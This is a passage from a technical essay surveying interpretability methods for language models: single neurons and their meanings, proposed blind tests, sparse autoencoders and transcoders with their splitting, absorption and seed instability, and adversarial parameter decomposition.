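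Counting poles instead of neurons also makes the result look a little better. If 90% of poles have one meaning, and a neuron's two poles are independent, then both poles have one meaning in 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons will still have two meanings, one for each sign, and ablating the neuron removes both. An automated pipeline would have to treat the two signs as separate units. Qwen3-32B has about 3.3 million poles. At the $0.39 to $1.70 per unit that Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost, describing them all would cost $1.3 million to $5.6 million. The 2% to 4% left unexplained would be 66,000 to 131,000 poles.

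Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind objects that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. Cammarata accepts that the percentages depend on what counts as one thing and on how many of the weak activations one includes. His neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which could count as one theme or several. He doesn't think the exact number matters much and cares more about why things share a neuron.

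### A blind test

A more serious worry than loose wording is that a capable explainer can find a theme in almost anything. Sharkey and colleagues had already warned that the strongest examples for an arbitrary direction often suggest a plausible explanation. When stuck, Cammarata asks how he would describe a neuron if he couldn't use groups of nouns, which helps him discover a V shape but also makes it easier to invent a connection. One meaning he reports is a feeling of righteousness when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. It is hard to know what would count as a failure for descriptions this specific and flexible. The "pr" neuron is much better evidence, because the decoded addresses could have contained something else.

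Decoys would show how often an explainer finds a theme that isn't there. Researchers could take the excerpts that excite two unrelated poles, pool them, and mix these false units with real ones. The explainer, without knowing which were which, would have to decide whether each unit had one main job. Suppose it finds one job in 95% of the poles that truly have one, and in 90% of all real poles. If it also finds one job in 5% of the decoys, the true share is about 94%. If it finds one in 80% of the decoys, the true share is 67%, and if it finds one in 90% of them, the audit is no evidence at all that any pole has a single job. (This assumes that the explainer treats real mixtures as it treats the decoys.)

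A matching test would distinguish recursive generalization from arbitrary packing more directly. A judge would see a neuron's main meaning and four possible offshoots, one from the same neuron and three from other neurons in the layer, and try to pick the one from the same neuron. If networks pack unrelated meanings together, the true offshoot will be no closer to the main meaning than the others, and the judge will be right about 25% of the time, however good it is at inventing connections. If neurons branch into related meanings, the judge should do far better. The four options would have to match in language, format and activation strength so that the judge couldn't rely on superficial clues. Either test would be cheap to run on a few hundred neurons and should probably come before anyone pays for millions of descriptions.

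### What neurons do in combination

Even a correct description of every neuron would leave out what neurons do together. Hindustan Times reports Nanda's concern that nobody could guarantee a complete picture. In a deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects might contribute to a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Qwen3-32B has about 1.3 trillion pairs of neurons, and separate descriptions cover none of them. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations matter is an open question.

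In his essay's one demonstration with a group of neurons, Qwen3-32B answers a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When he removes a group of 18 neurons, it answers "Simba", the character it has to identify before it can reach the right answer. The probability of "Scar" drops to 0.24, compared with 0.91 when he removes 18 random neurons from the same layers. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, investigated how much such a result proves, using smaller models and groups of 12 neurons. Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so he could test every one.

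In the first experiment, a small Qwen model chose between two possible capitals for a country. Yavuz picked the 12 neurons with the largest effects. Setting them to zero cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Zeroing the same 12 neurons also worked on new questions. Their values were almost the same for every question, however, so giving them the values they had on other questions did not change the model's preference. The neurons supplied a constant signal that the model needed, and Yavuz found no sign that they carried information about particular capitals, even though the zeroing results look like evidence of a circuit for capitals by the usual standards.

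His other experiment used riddles like the one about *The Lion King*. He copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into the full riddle. The intermediate answer then outranked the right one in 10 of 11 riddles for each of two models and in 8 of 10 for a third. Copying random neurons never had this effect. But copying activations from an unrelated riddle also greatly weakened the right answer, so part of the effect was disruption.

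The full group was rarely necessary. For *The Lion King*, four neurons were enough in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. In 17 of the 28 riddles where the full group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own. Such alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer, though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. He did not test Cammarata's 18 neurons, but his results suggest that an automated pipeline should test a group by giving its neurons their values from other inputs, as well as by comparing it with random neurons.

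Small groups may also account for only part of what a model does. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search of Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that work together, without specifying any behaviour in advance. The search found thousands of groups, for tasks ranging from grammatical agreement to arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed tests of necessity and sufficiency within at least one layer. The method may have missed groups on the other prompts, but the results don't show that such groups exist.

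Some abilities seem to involve far more neurons. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports tests on general patterns, such as a tipping point, that a model can recognise in both a collapsing ecosystem and a deadlocked legislature. Silencing the neurons for one pattern stopped the model from naming that pattern but not the topic. Each set contained 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4% of the total, and very few neurons served one pattern or topic alone. This needn't contradict Cammarata, since a neuron that responds only to sudden change could contribute to many patterns. But it means that "one main job" describes what activates a neuron better than it describes everything the network uses it for.

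### Training a network to have cleaner neurons

All these methods analyze networks that have already been trained. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the training instead. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one weight in a thousand nonzero in their sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, which makes it harder for the network to spread a concept over many neurons. They trained these models on Python code and, for each of a set of simple tasks, removed every part of the model that wasn't needed for the task.

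One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the circuit for this task, one neuron responds to any quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head later uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where the model outputs the matching mark. A person can follow the whole computation, including what the second neuron's positive and negative values mean. Across the tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predict text about as well.

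At a given size, a model with sparser weights is easier to interpret but predicts text less well. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their models also needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, which rules out training a frontier model this way. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps that translate activations between the two, so that researchers could study circuits in the sparse model and test them in the ordinary one. The results were preliminary.

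## Learned sparse features as the unit

Researchers train a second network to find better units in an unmodified model's activations more often than they train a model to have cleaner neurons. The second network is usually a sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose units are directions it learns without labelled examples.

### From activations to a list

An SAE works on the activations at one place in a model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a longer list of numbers f, one for each feature, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from that list:

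f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc), and x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec.

If σ is a function such as ReLU, no entry of f is negative, and after training most are zero. Each column of W_dec is the decoder direction of one feature. The rebuilt vector x̂ is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's activation, plus a constant vector. Each feature also has encoder weights, which determine when it is active.

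Training reduces the sum of the reconstruction error and a sparsity penalty:

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ.

Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the dictionary has the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can rebuild the activation exactly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5, so training favours the single feature.

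The penalty also makes the SAE understate its activations. In the example, an activation of 4.95 gives a slightly lower loss than the correct value of 5. Newer designs avoid this. A TopK SAE has no penalty and keeps only the k largest activations, while a JumpReLU SAE learns a threshold for each feature and sets any activation below it to zero.

Once the dictionary is trained, a pipeline can loop over its features as it would over neurons and ablate any feature by subtracting its contribution from x. But according to Barez and colleagues, 10% to 50% of the features in a badly tuned dictionary can be dead, meaning they almost never activate.

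A transcoder has the same encoder and decoder but a different target. It reads the input of an MLP block and learns to reproduce the block's output, so it stands in for the block's computation, whereas an SAE only rewrites a vector that the model has already computed. This makes connections between features easy to read. If one transcoder feature comes before another, its direct contribution at the same token position is

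contribution = (earlier feature's activation) × (its decoder direction · later feature's encoder weights).

The dot product in the second bracket depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. If it is 0.3 and the earlier feature has an activation of 4, the contribution is 1.2. (In practice, researchers also correct for the model's rescaling steps.)

### Stitching dictionaries together

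If a dictionary listed everything a layer represents, a larger one would add nothing. Leask and colleagues tested this with eight SAEs for one layer of GPT-2 small, ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. They inserted features from a larger SAE into a smaller one, a method they call stitching.

Leask and colleagues first measured the cosine similarity between each larger-SAE feature's decoder direction and every decoder direction in the smaller SAE. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Features with no counterpart above 0.7 tended to reduce the smaller SAE's reconstruction error when inserted, so they carried information that it lacked. Features with a close counterpart tended to increase the error because the SAE then counted the same information twice, so the researchers had to insert those features in place of their counterparts.

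Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest SAE, 657 (43%) had no close counterpart in the smallest. One of them responds to "make sure", and its similarity to the nearest directions in the smallest SAE was only about 0.3. On text where this feature was active, the smallest SAE's squared error was 3.29, compared with 2.52 for the larger one. On other text, the errors were 2.70 and 2.23. A pipeline that labels the smallest SAE's features would have no label for "make sure", although GPT-2 represents it.

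The error was still falling at the largest sizes, from 1.21 with 49,152 features to 1.14 with 98,304. Some of that improvement may have come from finer versions of existing features, but nothing in the results suggests a size at which the list of features is complete.

Larger dictionaries also tend to combine concepts that smaller ones represent separately. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and each shape, needs two of them to represent a blue square. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, needs only one, so the sparsity penalty favours it. With 100 colours and 100 shapes, a pipeline would have to describe 10,000 combinations instead of 200 basic features.

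Leask and colleagues trained an SAE on another SAE's decoder directions to find out whether real features are combinations of this kind. This "meta-SAE" learned 2,304 pieces from 49,152 directions and used about four pieces on average to rebuild each direction. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into pieces for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital "E". A feature for rugby included pieces for sport, Ireland and words that start with "R".

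GPT-4o-mini used descriptions of a feature's pieces to pick the feature out of five candidates, and was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The pieces also closely resembled the features of ordinary SAEs of about the same size. Leask and colleagues conclude that large dictionaries are partly built from the features of small ones, so neither size gives the basic units.

The evidence that learned features are incomplete seems stronger than the evidence that they are not atomic. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, and some of the parts it found were odd, such as Californian cities for the Android operating system. Even when a direction is close to a sum of others, later layers may not use the parts separately. Testing whether they do would require intervening on each part.

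### Splitting and absorption

Feature splitting is the simplest effect of a larger dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger SAE, it split into three features, for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that an SAE for Gemma-2-2B had separate features for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and a capital "L". Either one feature or two could be more useful, depending on the purpose.

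Because features split, the number of features a pipeline finds depends on the chosen dictionary size as well as the model. Labels also don't transfer cleanly between dictionaries, since "starts with L" would be too broad for either new feature. But software can detect a split. Chanin and colleagues trained a small classifier for a concept on the best feature, then on the best two, and so on. For the letter L, accuracy jumped when they added the second feature.

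Absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" starts with S, so a natural dictionary would activate both a "starts with S" feature and a "short" feature for it. If the two directions are at right angles and each has strength 1, the activations sum to 2. The SAE can instead point the "short" feature halfway between the two directions, give it an activation of 1.41, and switch the "starts with S" feature off. The reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty is lower.

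Chanin and colleagues reproduced this with four artificial concepts. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. They then made one concept, present in 5% of the data, occur only alongside a more general concept present in 25%. The feature that appeared to detect the general concept stopped activating whenever the specific one was present, so it missed a fifth of the general concept's occurrences.

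They found the same thing in Gemma-2-2B. Feature 6510 of one SAE looks like a detector for words that start with S, but it is inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" activates instead. Its direction contains only about a fifth as much of the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510's does, but it activates about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. When they first removed the "starts with S" part from its direction, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

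A pipeline would label these features "words starting with S" and "the word 'short'". Neither label would show that the second feature supplies the first letter, and the feature count would look normal. An inactive feature is therefore weak evidence that its concept is absent from the input, and a missing label is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the concept. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. None of the Gemma SAEs matched an ordinary linear probe at identifying first letters. A probe is probably the better detector when the concept is known in advance and labelled examples are available.

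### Different dictionaries from different seeds

Labels may not even carry over between two SAEs of the same size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed, the number that determines the random initial weights. They matched the features one to one and counted a match as shared if the encoder weights and the decoder directions both had a similarity of at least 0.7. The SAEs shared 42% of their 32,768 features for an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B.

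Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched features only slowly. With nine SAEs for the Pythia layer, about 35% of one SAE's features, more than 11,000, still had no match in any of the other eight. Their labels would be useless to anyone working with one of those other SAEs, even though many of the labels are good. One unmatched feature, described as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, had a detection score of 0.87, while its nearest counterpart in a second SAE responded to fragments of words. The second SAE may represent the same information through a different set of features, so a missing label doesn't show that the model lacks the concept.

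*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) measured this for individual features. The team trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%. This isn't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%, because the newer study used a different model and dictionary size and didn't require encoder weights to match. Most features reappeared in nearly every run or in almost none. The next table shows how these two extremes depended on the type of SAE. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces.

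| Type of SAE | Features active per token | Explained variance | In at least 95% of other runs | In at most 5% of other runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with a penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The oldest design was the most stable but reproduced the activations least accurately. More training reduced the share of unstable features in the TopK SAEs, but about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

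Removing a set of stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable set was larger because those features were active less than half as often. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of the descriptions of stable ones, and GPT-5 predicted from the description alone whether a feature was stable with 88% accuracy. A pipeline could use these predictions as a rough filter without training a second SAE.

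As a group, though, unstable features span nearly the same subspace from one run to the next, so they aren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues explain this with 100 artificial concepts in a 32-dimensional space, 20 of which lie in the same plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 in nearly every run, but the features for the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of directions can describe the same plane, and each run learned a different set. If real features behave the same way, the reproducible unit is the plane, and a pipeline that labels one direction at a time will miss it. Gerasimov and colleagues don't claim that this explains every unstable feature.

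Stability also helps distinguish a trained model from a random one, which description scores failed to do in Heap and colleagues' experiments. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, although the features could still have high detection scores. They also pooled the features of several runs, removed near-duplicates, kept the ones that reappeared most often, and briefly trained the resulting dictionary. It was much more stable than an ordinary one and explained almost as much variance. However, pooling requires training several SAEs for every layer.

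### Judging the dictionary as a whole

The average description score is a poor summary of a dictionary because a dictionary can fail in many ways. Zhang and Wang judge the dictionary as a whole against their ideal, in which units and concepts match one-to-one and only a few units are active on any input. They call a set of units that meets this standard an atomic interpretable unit basis.

They argue that tests for mixed meanings and for duplicate features should give more weight to the features that contribute most, because mistakes about them distort more of an explanation. The dictionaries have thousands of features, but in the median SAE the ten most frequently active ones supplied 7.8% of the total activation on an input. To test a label, they show a language model three texts on which the feature has low, medium and high activation and ask it to put them in order, which it would get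 right one time in six by guessing.

Across more than 600 SAEs, the quarter of features with the largest average share of the activation scored 61.8%, and the rest scored 64.1%. Zhang and Wang present this as a systematic failure of the most important features. The gap is statistically clear, but it is small and depends on the SAE design. TopK SAEs and their batch variant showed a gap of about five or six points, while Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap.

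In the median SAE, features in the top quarter were 1.64 times as likely as the average feature to be part of a near-duplicate pair, counting pairs by the similarity of their decoder directions. A pipeline can miss near-duplicates because they may be active on different text. In an SAE for Pythia-160M, one feature responds to "the" and another to words such as "whose". In a sample, they were active 316 and 57 times, but only seven times together. Adding either feature's direction to the model's activations raised the logit of the same word, "aim", by similar amounts (0.56 and 0.61).

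Zhang and Wang call this sharding. A pipeline that describes features by their inputs would label these two features differently and count them as two units, even though they have much the same effect. If it ablated only one to test whether the effect mattered, it would miss every case in which the other was active. Among pairs with similar decoder directions, an average of 21.5% were active in largely separate places, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one feature was active mostly where the other was also active. Comparing decoder directions before labelling takes little computation and would show which features a pipeline should examine together.

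### Descriptions from weights and connections

The choice between an SAE and a transcoder also affects what evidence an explainer can use. Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed two methods that rely on a transcoder's readable connections. One of them, WeightLens, describes features without a text dataset or an explainer language model. It first compares a feature's encoder weights with the vector for every token in the vocabulary and keeps the extreme matches, which for Gemma-2-2B are tokens that score more than 4.5 standard deviations above average. It then finds earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one and adds their tokens as candidates. The description consists of the candidates that activate the feature when run through the model.

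WeightLens found valid descriptions for 59% of transcoder features in GPT-2 small, 33% in Gemma-2-2B and 25% in Llama-3.2-1B. In Gemma and Llama, the share dropped in the middle layers, where features depend more on context. Text written from WeightLens descriptions was generally better at activating the features than text written from activation-based descriptions. But the features also activated on text that the WeightLens descriptions didn't cover, presumably because WeightLens only finds triggers that work without context. When WeightLens found no valid description, the usual methods also did badly.

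CircuitLens deals with context by showing the explainer only the tokens that contributed to a feature's activation. It also traces which of the model's next words depend on the feature. One Gemma feature activates on the word "on" and certain verbs, which suggests little about its purpose. Its main effect is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

CircuitLens also groups the texts that activate a feature by which earlier features and attention heads caused the activation. In layer 7 of Gemma-2-2B, it found an average of 4.5 groups per feature, compared with about one in layer 0. The number depends on the clustering settings, so some groups may be variants of a single mechanism. Still, the result suggests that one label per feature is often not enough, even though researchers designed these features to have one meaning.

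WeightLens can't be applied directly to SAEs. With transcoders, however, changing a single feature rarely had much effect on the model's output. Golimblevskaia and colleagues attribute this to redundancy and note that steering works well with SAEs trained on the residual stream. Transcoders would therefore be better for a pipeline that traces causes, but SAEs would probably be better for steering the model.

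### Units that are not single directions

All these methods assume that each thing a network represents has its own direction. The days of the week are a well-known exception. Leask and colleagues cite work in which a group of SAE features for the days of the week in GPT-2 together form a circle, and no single direction captures the order of the days around it.

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, study such curved shapes in general and find that an SAE can capture one in two ways. A small group of features can span the entire shape, or many features can each cover a small region of it. For the weekdays, three directions 120 degrees apart could reach every point on the circle. But if one of them pointed at Monday, it would be active at varying strengths from Saturday to Wednesday, so it would be hard for an explainer to label. Seven features,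 one for each day, could be labeled perfectly, but the list would not show that Sunday comes just before Monday. A pipeline can avoid both problems only by analyzing the features as a group.

The order of words in a sentence causes another problem. Suppose the vector for "cats" is (1, 2) and the vector for "dogs" is (3, 1). If a network only added up the vectors of the words it had read, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would both contain the sum (4, 3), and the network couldn't tell who was chasing whom. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* proposes that networks multiply a vector for each word, the filler, by a vector for its position, the role, before adding:

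representation = W(Σ fillerᵢ ⊗ roleᵢ) + b.

The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every entry of one vector by every entry of the other. With the roles subject = (1, 0) and object = (0, 1), the subject's vector goes in the first two places and the object's in the last two. Leaving out the verb, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). The matrix W then mixes the entries, so a real network would not have this tidy layout.

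To test the proposal, the researchers fitted this formula to the activations of OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and language. When they replaced the model's activations for the input with the formula's output at every layer, accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points. They also edited single pairs, for example by subtracting "polite" as a description of the object and adding it back as a description of the subject. GPT-OSS then treated "The economists stopped the polite tourists" as though the economists were the polite ones. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90% of the time.

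An SAE could still have a feature for each pair, since "cats as the subject" is a single direction once both vectors are fixed, but the number of features would grow quickly. One experiment used lists of three to five words, with 300 possible words and 12 possible positions. A dictionary of pairs would need 3,600 features, while the formula needs 312 vectors and a rule for combining them. The formula also worked for many pairs that the researchers had left out when fitting it, which would be unlikely if the network stored every pair as an unrelated item. On GPT-OSS, the formula clearly passed this test for five of the six tasks and failed it for arithmetic.

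This is good evidence that some causal units have an internal structure that a flat list of features leaves out, but the method can't yet replace SAEs. People had to propose the roles for each task, the inputs followed fixed templates, and the GPT-OSS experiments took more than 3,000 GPU hours. The choice of roles also mattered, since roles based on each task's own structure worked better than plain word order. An earlier version of the method learned the roles by itself, and automating the search would require something similar for much more varied text.

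### Using features that are not canonical

Most researchers who have documented these problems don't conclude that SAEs are useless. Like Leask and colleagues, Paulo and Belrose take a pragmatic view, recommending that a dictionary be treated as a useful way to divide up activations rather than a list of what the model truly uses. A dictionary can be useful in this way even if a second training run finds different features. For example, a feature for Supreme Court citations that helps explain why a model gave a certain answer remains helpful even if another seed would have divided the same information differently.

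The feature still has to pass a causal test. Barez and colleagues suggest checking whether ablating it removes the concept from the model's responses, whether activating it alone produces the concept, and whether its effects are limited to that concept. All three checks can be automated. Sparse features suit exploratory work, where the aim is to discover what a model might be computing and a false lead wastes only time. Barez and colleagues consider supervised methods such as probes and distributed alignment search more direct when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

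Changing the model may also make its features easier to identify. Barez and colleagues describe recent work that fine-tunes a language model together with its SAE while keeping the decoder directions nearly at right angles to one another. Each activation then has only one possible description in terms of the features, and software can recover it reliably. However, the resulting units belong to the fine-tuned model, so using them to explain the original would require showing that both models compute their answers in the same way.

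## Components of the weights as the unit

A sparse autoencoder or transcoder is a second network, and it can reproduce the first network's activations by a different computation, because activations are only the results of a computation. The weights and nonlinear functions perform the computation, and Sharkey and colleagues had already criticised the field for neglecting the weights. Parameter decomposition divides the weights into pieces that add up to the network's weight matrices.

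If researchers split a model's weights into components and delete some of them, the rest is still a valid set of weights for the same architecture, so they can run it and compare its output with the original's. A learned dictionary doesn't allow this check. A transcoder, for example, is much wider than the MLP block it replaces, so it can perform computations that the block couldn't. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) argues that this mismatch also makes it hard to know which weights to edit to change a behaviour, or how the model will act on text unlike the text that researchers studied.

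### Dividing a matrix

The simplest piece of a matrix is a rank-one matrix, which has a read direction v and a write direction u. For an input vector x it computes

(uvᵀ)x = (v · x)u,

so it measures how far x points along v and outputs that amount of u. With v = (0.6, 0.8) and u = (2, 0), the input (3, 4) gives v · x = 5 and the output (10, 0). The input (4, −3) gives v · x = 0 and no output, so a researcher could delete this piece on that input without changing anything. Parameter decomposition assumes that most inputs use only a small part of the weights in this way.

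There are infinitely many ways to write a matrix as a sum of such pieces, so a method needs criteria for choosing among them. According to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD) was designed to find components that add up to the original weights and have low rank, with few needed on any one input. Each APD component was a complete set of weights, so 100 components took 100 times as much memory as the model. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), used rank-one pieces of single matrices and tested them by random ablation, so it needed fewer computing resources and was less sensitive to its settings. Both date from 2025, and their developers tested them mainly on toy models.

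In May 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues published adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), the first of these methods to decompose a whole language model.

### Causal importance and adversarial ablation

VPD writes each weight matrix W as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder Δ:

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + Δ.

There can be more subcomponents than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

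VPD assigns each subcomponent a number g between 0 and 1 at each token. This number, called causal importance, measures how much the model relies on the subcomponent there. If g is 0, removing the subcomponent at that token, wholly or partly, should not change the model's output. If g is 1, the subcomponent has to stay. A separate transformer predicts g for every subcomponent from the model's activations. By its published dimensions, it has about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model being explained.

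To train the system, VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the mask is always 1. If g is 0, the mask can take any value from 0 to 1, and if g is 0.4 it can take any value from 0.4 to 1. The remainder always has g = 0. VPD chooses r in two ways. It draws random values, and it also runs an adversarial optimiser that adjusts r by gradient ascent to damage the output as much as possible. Training then changes the subcomponents and the predicted values of g to limit the damage. The measure of damage is the KL divergence between the original and masked models' predictions, which is 0 when they are identical.

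The training loss has five terms:

| Loss term | What increases it | What it enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Damage from the worst masks the optimiser finds | Unimportant subcomponents are removable in any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Damage from random masks | The same on average; it also keeps training from stalling early |
| Importance minimality | High values of g | Few subcomponents are important at any one token |
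| Frequency minimality | Subcomponents that are important at many tokens | Each subcomponent does something simple |
| Size of the remainder | Large entries in Δ | The subcomponents add up to the original weights without much help from Δ |

The frequency term is necessary because a single rank-one matrix can contain two unrelated mechanisms. Some decompositions had subcomponents that did one thing when v · x was strongly positive and something unrelated when it was strongly negative, much like the two poles of a neuron. Suppose one subcomponent is important at eight tokens in a batch, four for each mechanism. Splitting it into one subcomponent per mechanism leaves the importance term unchanged at eight. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's count by log₂(1 + count), so the split lowers it from 8 × log₂9, about 25, to 2 × 4 × log₂5, about 19.

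### Two components that cancel

Testing every combination of masks matters because two components may be removable together but not separately. Suppose that on some input component A adds 3 to a logit, component B subtracts 3, and the rest of the network contributes 1. The logit is 1 with both components and 1 without either, so a method that only tested removing all the unimportant components at once could label both as unimportant. But removing A alone changes the logit to −2, and removing B alone changes it to 4.

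If VPD set g to 0 for both, the adversarial optimiser could keep A and remove B, which would give an error of 3. Setting g to 1 for A alone wouldn't help, because B's mask could still fall to 0. The error disappears only when both have g = 1, so VPD has to count both as important. This seems right, because the network computes both contributions, and an explanation that left them out would fail if someone edited one of them.

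Random masks can easily miss this kind of fault. If both masks are random, the average error is 1 instead of 3. With 100 such pairs, the errors from random masks partly cancel and typically total about 10, but the worst case is 300.

However, an unconstrained adversarial optimiser would be too strict. Suppose 100 circuits that the model isn't using on some input each add a little noise to a logit, half of them +0.1 and half −0.1. The noise sums to 0, but removing all the negative circuits raises the logit by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues would still like to call these circuits unimportant, so when they evaluate a decomposition, they make the optimiser use the same r for every text in a batch. The optimiser can then exploit only faults that affect many texts, though they don't know how much robustness is enough.

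To combine results, the last step of an automated pipeline, components need some robustness to which other components are present. A fake decomposition could have one component for each training text, built to give the right output on that text alone. It would reproduce the model perfectly but would only be a lookup table. VPD rules this out by requiring each component to be harmless on every text where it is unimportant, whichever other components are present. For the same reason, if one text needs components A and B and another needs C and D, a network with all four should handle both texts, so a pipeline can merge the two explanations.

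### Results on a small language model

VPD was used to decompose a model with four layers and 67 million parameters, about 28 million of them outside the matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. It divided the model's other 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were ever used to a meaningful extent. On average, 205 subcomponents were important at each token, or 2.1% of those in use.

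The next table shows how well the model predicts text with different parts of the decomposition. The last column shows what fraction of its training the original model had completed when it predicted equally well.

| Weights used | Prediction loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 27% |
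| Only subcomponents with g above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Loss falls quickly early in training and slowly later. The original model reached a loss of 2.94 after 12% of its training run and spent the rest getting to 2.71, so the 12% figure doesn't mean that the subcomponents lose most of what the model learned. The corresponding figure for replacing one layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million features was 10%. The two models are too different to compare closely, but VPD replaces the weights of every layer rather than just one.

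Adversarial masks reveal a larger weakness. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of optimising the masks, 3.8 after 80 and 40 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gave 67. Removing certain sets of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore severely damages the model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that VPD only partly meets its own requirement that these subcomponents be removable in any combination.

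Bushnaq and colleagues also replaced all four MLP blocks with transcoders and compared the results with VPD's. VPD increased the prediction loss less for a given number of active units, under three ways of counting them. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to reproduce each block separately. When the transcoders were also trained on the final output, the best of them outperformed VPD under the conditions they were trained for. One set trained on the original model's activations increased the loss by 0.23, compared with about 0.42 for VPD.

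These transcoders did much worse when the conditions changed. Those trained on clean activations increased the loss by 2.9 to 3.5 when each one received activations that already contained the errors of earlier transcoders. VPD's increase stayed between 0.32 and 0.42 in all the conditions tested. The transcoders apparently learned to suit one set-up instead of copying what each block does. This is probably the best evidence that VPD's subcomponents are closer to the model's own computation.

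### Descriptions and splitting

A pipeline can describe subcomponents in much the same way as it describes sparse autoencoder features. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a label of about eight words for each of 10,000 subcomponents. Its input for each was up to 30 text excerpts marked with causal importance, along with statistics on the tokens where the subcomponent was important and the tokens the model under study predicted there. The labels had some mistakes. For example, two omitted that their subcomponents respond mainly to tokens near the start of a text.

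The subcomponents' coherence was tested by giving a language model several excerpts that activated a unit and one that didn't, and asking it to find the intruder. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. VPD scored about as well as ordinary transcoders and better than transcoders trained on the final output, but only when causal importances below 0.1 were ignored. This cutoff seems reasonable because it barely changed the prediction loss (2.95 instead of 2.94).

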